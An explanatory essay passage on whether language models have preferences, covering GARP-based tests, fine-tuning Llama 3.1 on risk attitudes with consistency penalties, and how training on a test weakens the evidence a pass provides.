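Andrews notes that the penalty doesn't favour any objective over another, so a model could score zero on it while pursuing a terrible one. He wants developers to use the penalty alongside other kinds of training.

As Andrews describes *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) took a model that forecasts series of numbers over time and trained it further on artificial data that satisfied GARP, which made it substantially better at predicting what consumers choose. If the model's forecasts satisfy GARP, that is a claim about the consumers it predicts, not about the model's own preferences. The same distinction applies to chatbots. GPT-3.5 was instructed to act as a human decision maker, so its answers may also have been forecasts of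 someone else's choices.

Buchanan and Foster trained preferences into a model. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 model, adjusting its weights until the gap between its scores for A and B matched a chosen formula. One version had a target β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another had a target of 0.0045. On portfolios the model hadn't seen in training, the estimated β was 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but the targets are about four and three and a half of the paper's own standard errors away from the estimates, although the differences are tiny in practice.

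The training also penalized inconsistency, including favouring an option for its letter, changing the odds when a worse option was added, and choosing in cycles. The appendix compares this training with an earlier version that mainly trained the model to match the formula.

| Version | Identical options treated alike | Odds unaffected by a worse option | Transitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.0001, earlier version | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
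| β = 0.0001, consistency trained | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.0045, earlier version | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.0045, consistency trained | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A score of 1 is perfect in each column. The penalties mostly worked, but the second model became slightly less transitive even though the training penalized cycles. Five of its 120 scored triples were cyclic. Reducing one kind of inconsistency can increase another, so a developer who trains against a single measure should check the others.

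### What a trained pass is worth

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have preferences or not. Suppose also that 95 percent of models with preferences pass a test, while models without them choose at random and pass 0.1 percent of the time, as on the GPT-3.5 budgets. A pass then raises the probability that the model has preferences from 50 to 99.9 percent. If developers train every model on the test, so that 90 percent of those without preferences also pass, a pass raises the probability only to 51 percent.

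A shortcut such as halving the points would also reduce the penalty to zero, and may be easier to learn than a ranking. Buchanan and Foster ran into this problem in their training and added terms to stop the model from meeting its target by always favouring the first letter.

Developers can check for shortcuts by excluding a whole kind of choice from training, such as swaps or direct choices between bundles. If the model's choices of that kind still fit the ranking that its budget choices imply, training has produced something more general than a shortcut.

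A trained preference can still be a real one. People acquire many of their tastes from parents and advertisers, and we still consider those tastes their own. On the consistency reading, a pass counts however the chooser came to produce it. On the dispositional reading, training can create the disposition that the test is meant to detect. The fine-tuned Llama models' scores on new portfolios follow the formula almost exactly, so the models have a stable attitude to risk in choices between portfolios.

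Training on the test weakens the mentalist reading most. A pass without such training was already only weak evidence of an inner evaluation, but it needed explaining, and one possible explanation was that the model had a ranking. After training on the test, the training is enough to explain the pass. Consistency that appears while a developer trains a model for something else, such as completing long tasks, would still need explaining, so it is worth recording which tests appeared in a model's training, as economists record which goods and prices they fixed in advance.

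Some researchers doubt that these tests suit language models at all. Andrews notes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) dispute whether rational-choice theory is the right foundation for describing what these systems do. Financial advice illustrates one reason for doubt. A good adviser recommends safe investments to a nervous retiree and riskier ones to a young engineer. If an economist treated all the adviser's recommendations as one person's choices, they would fail GARP, and the adviser could pass only by serving some clients badly.
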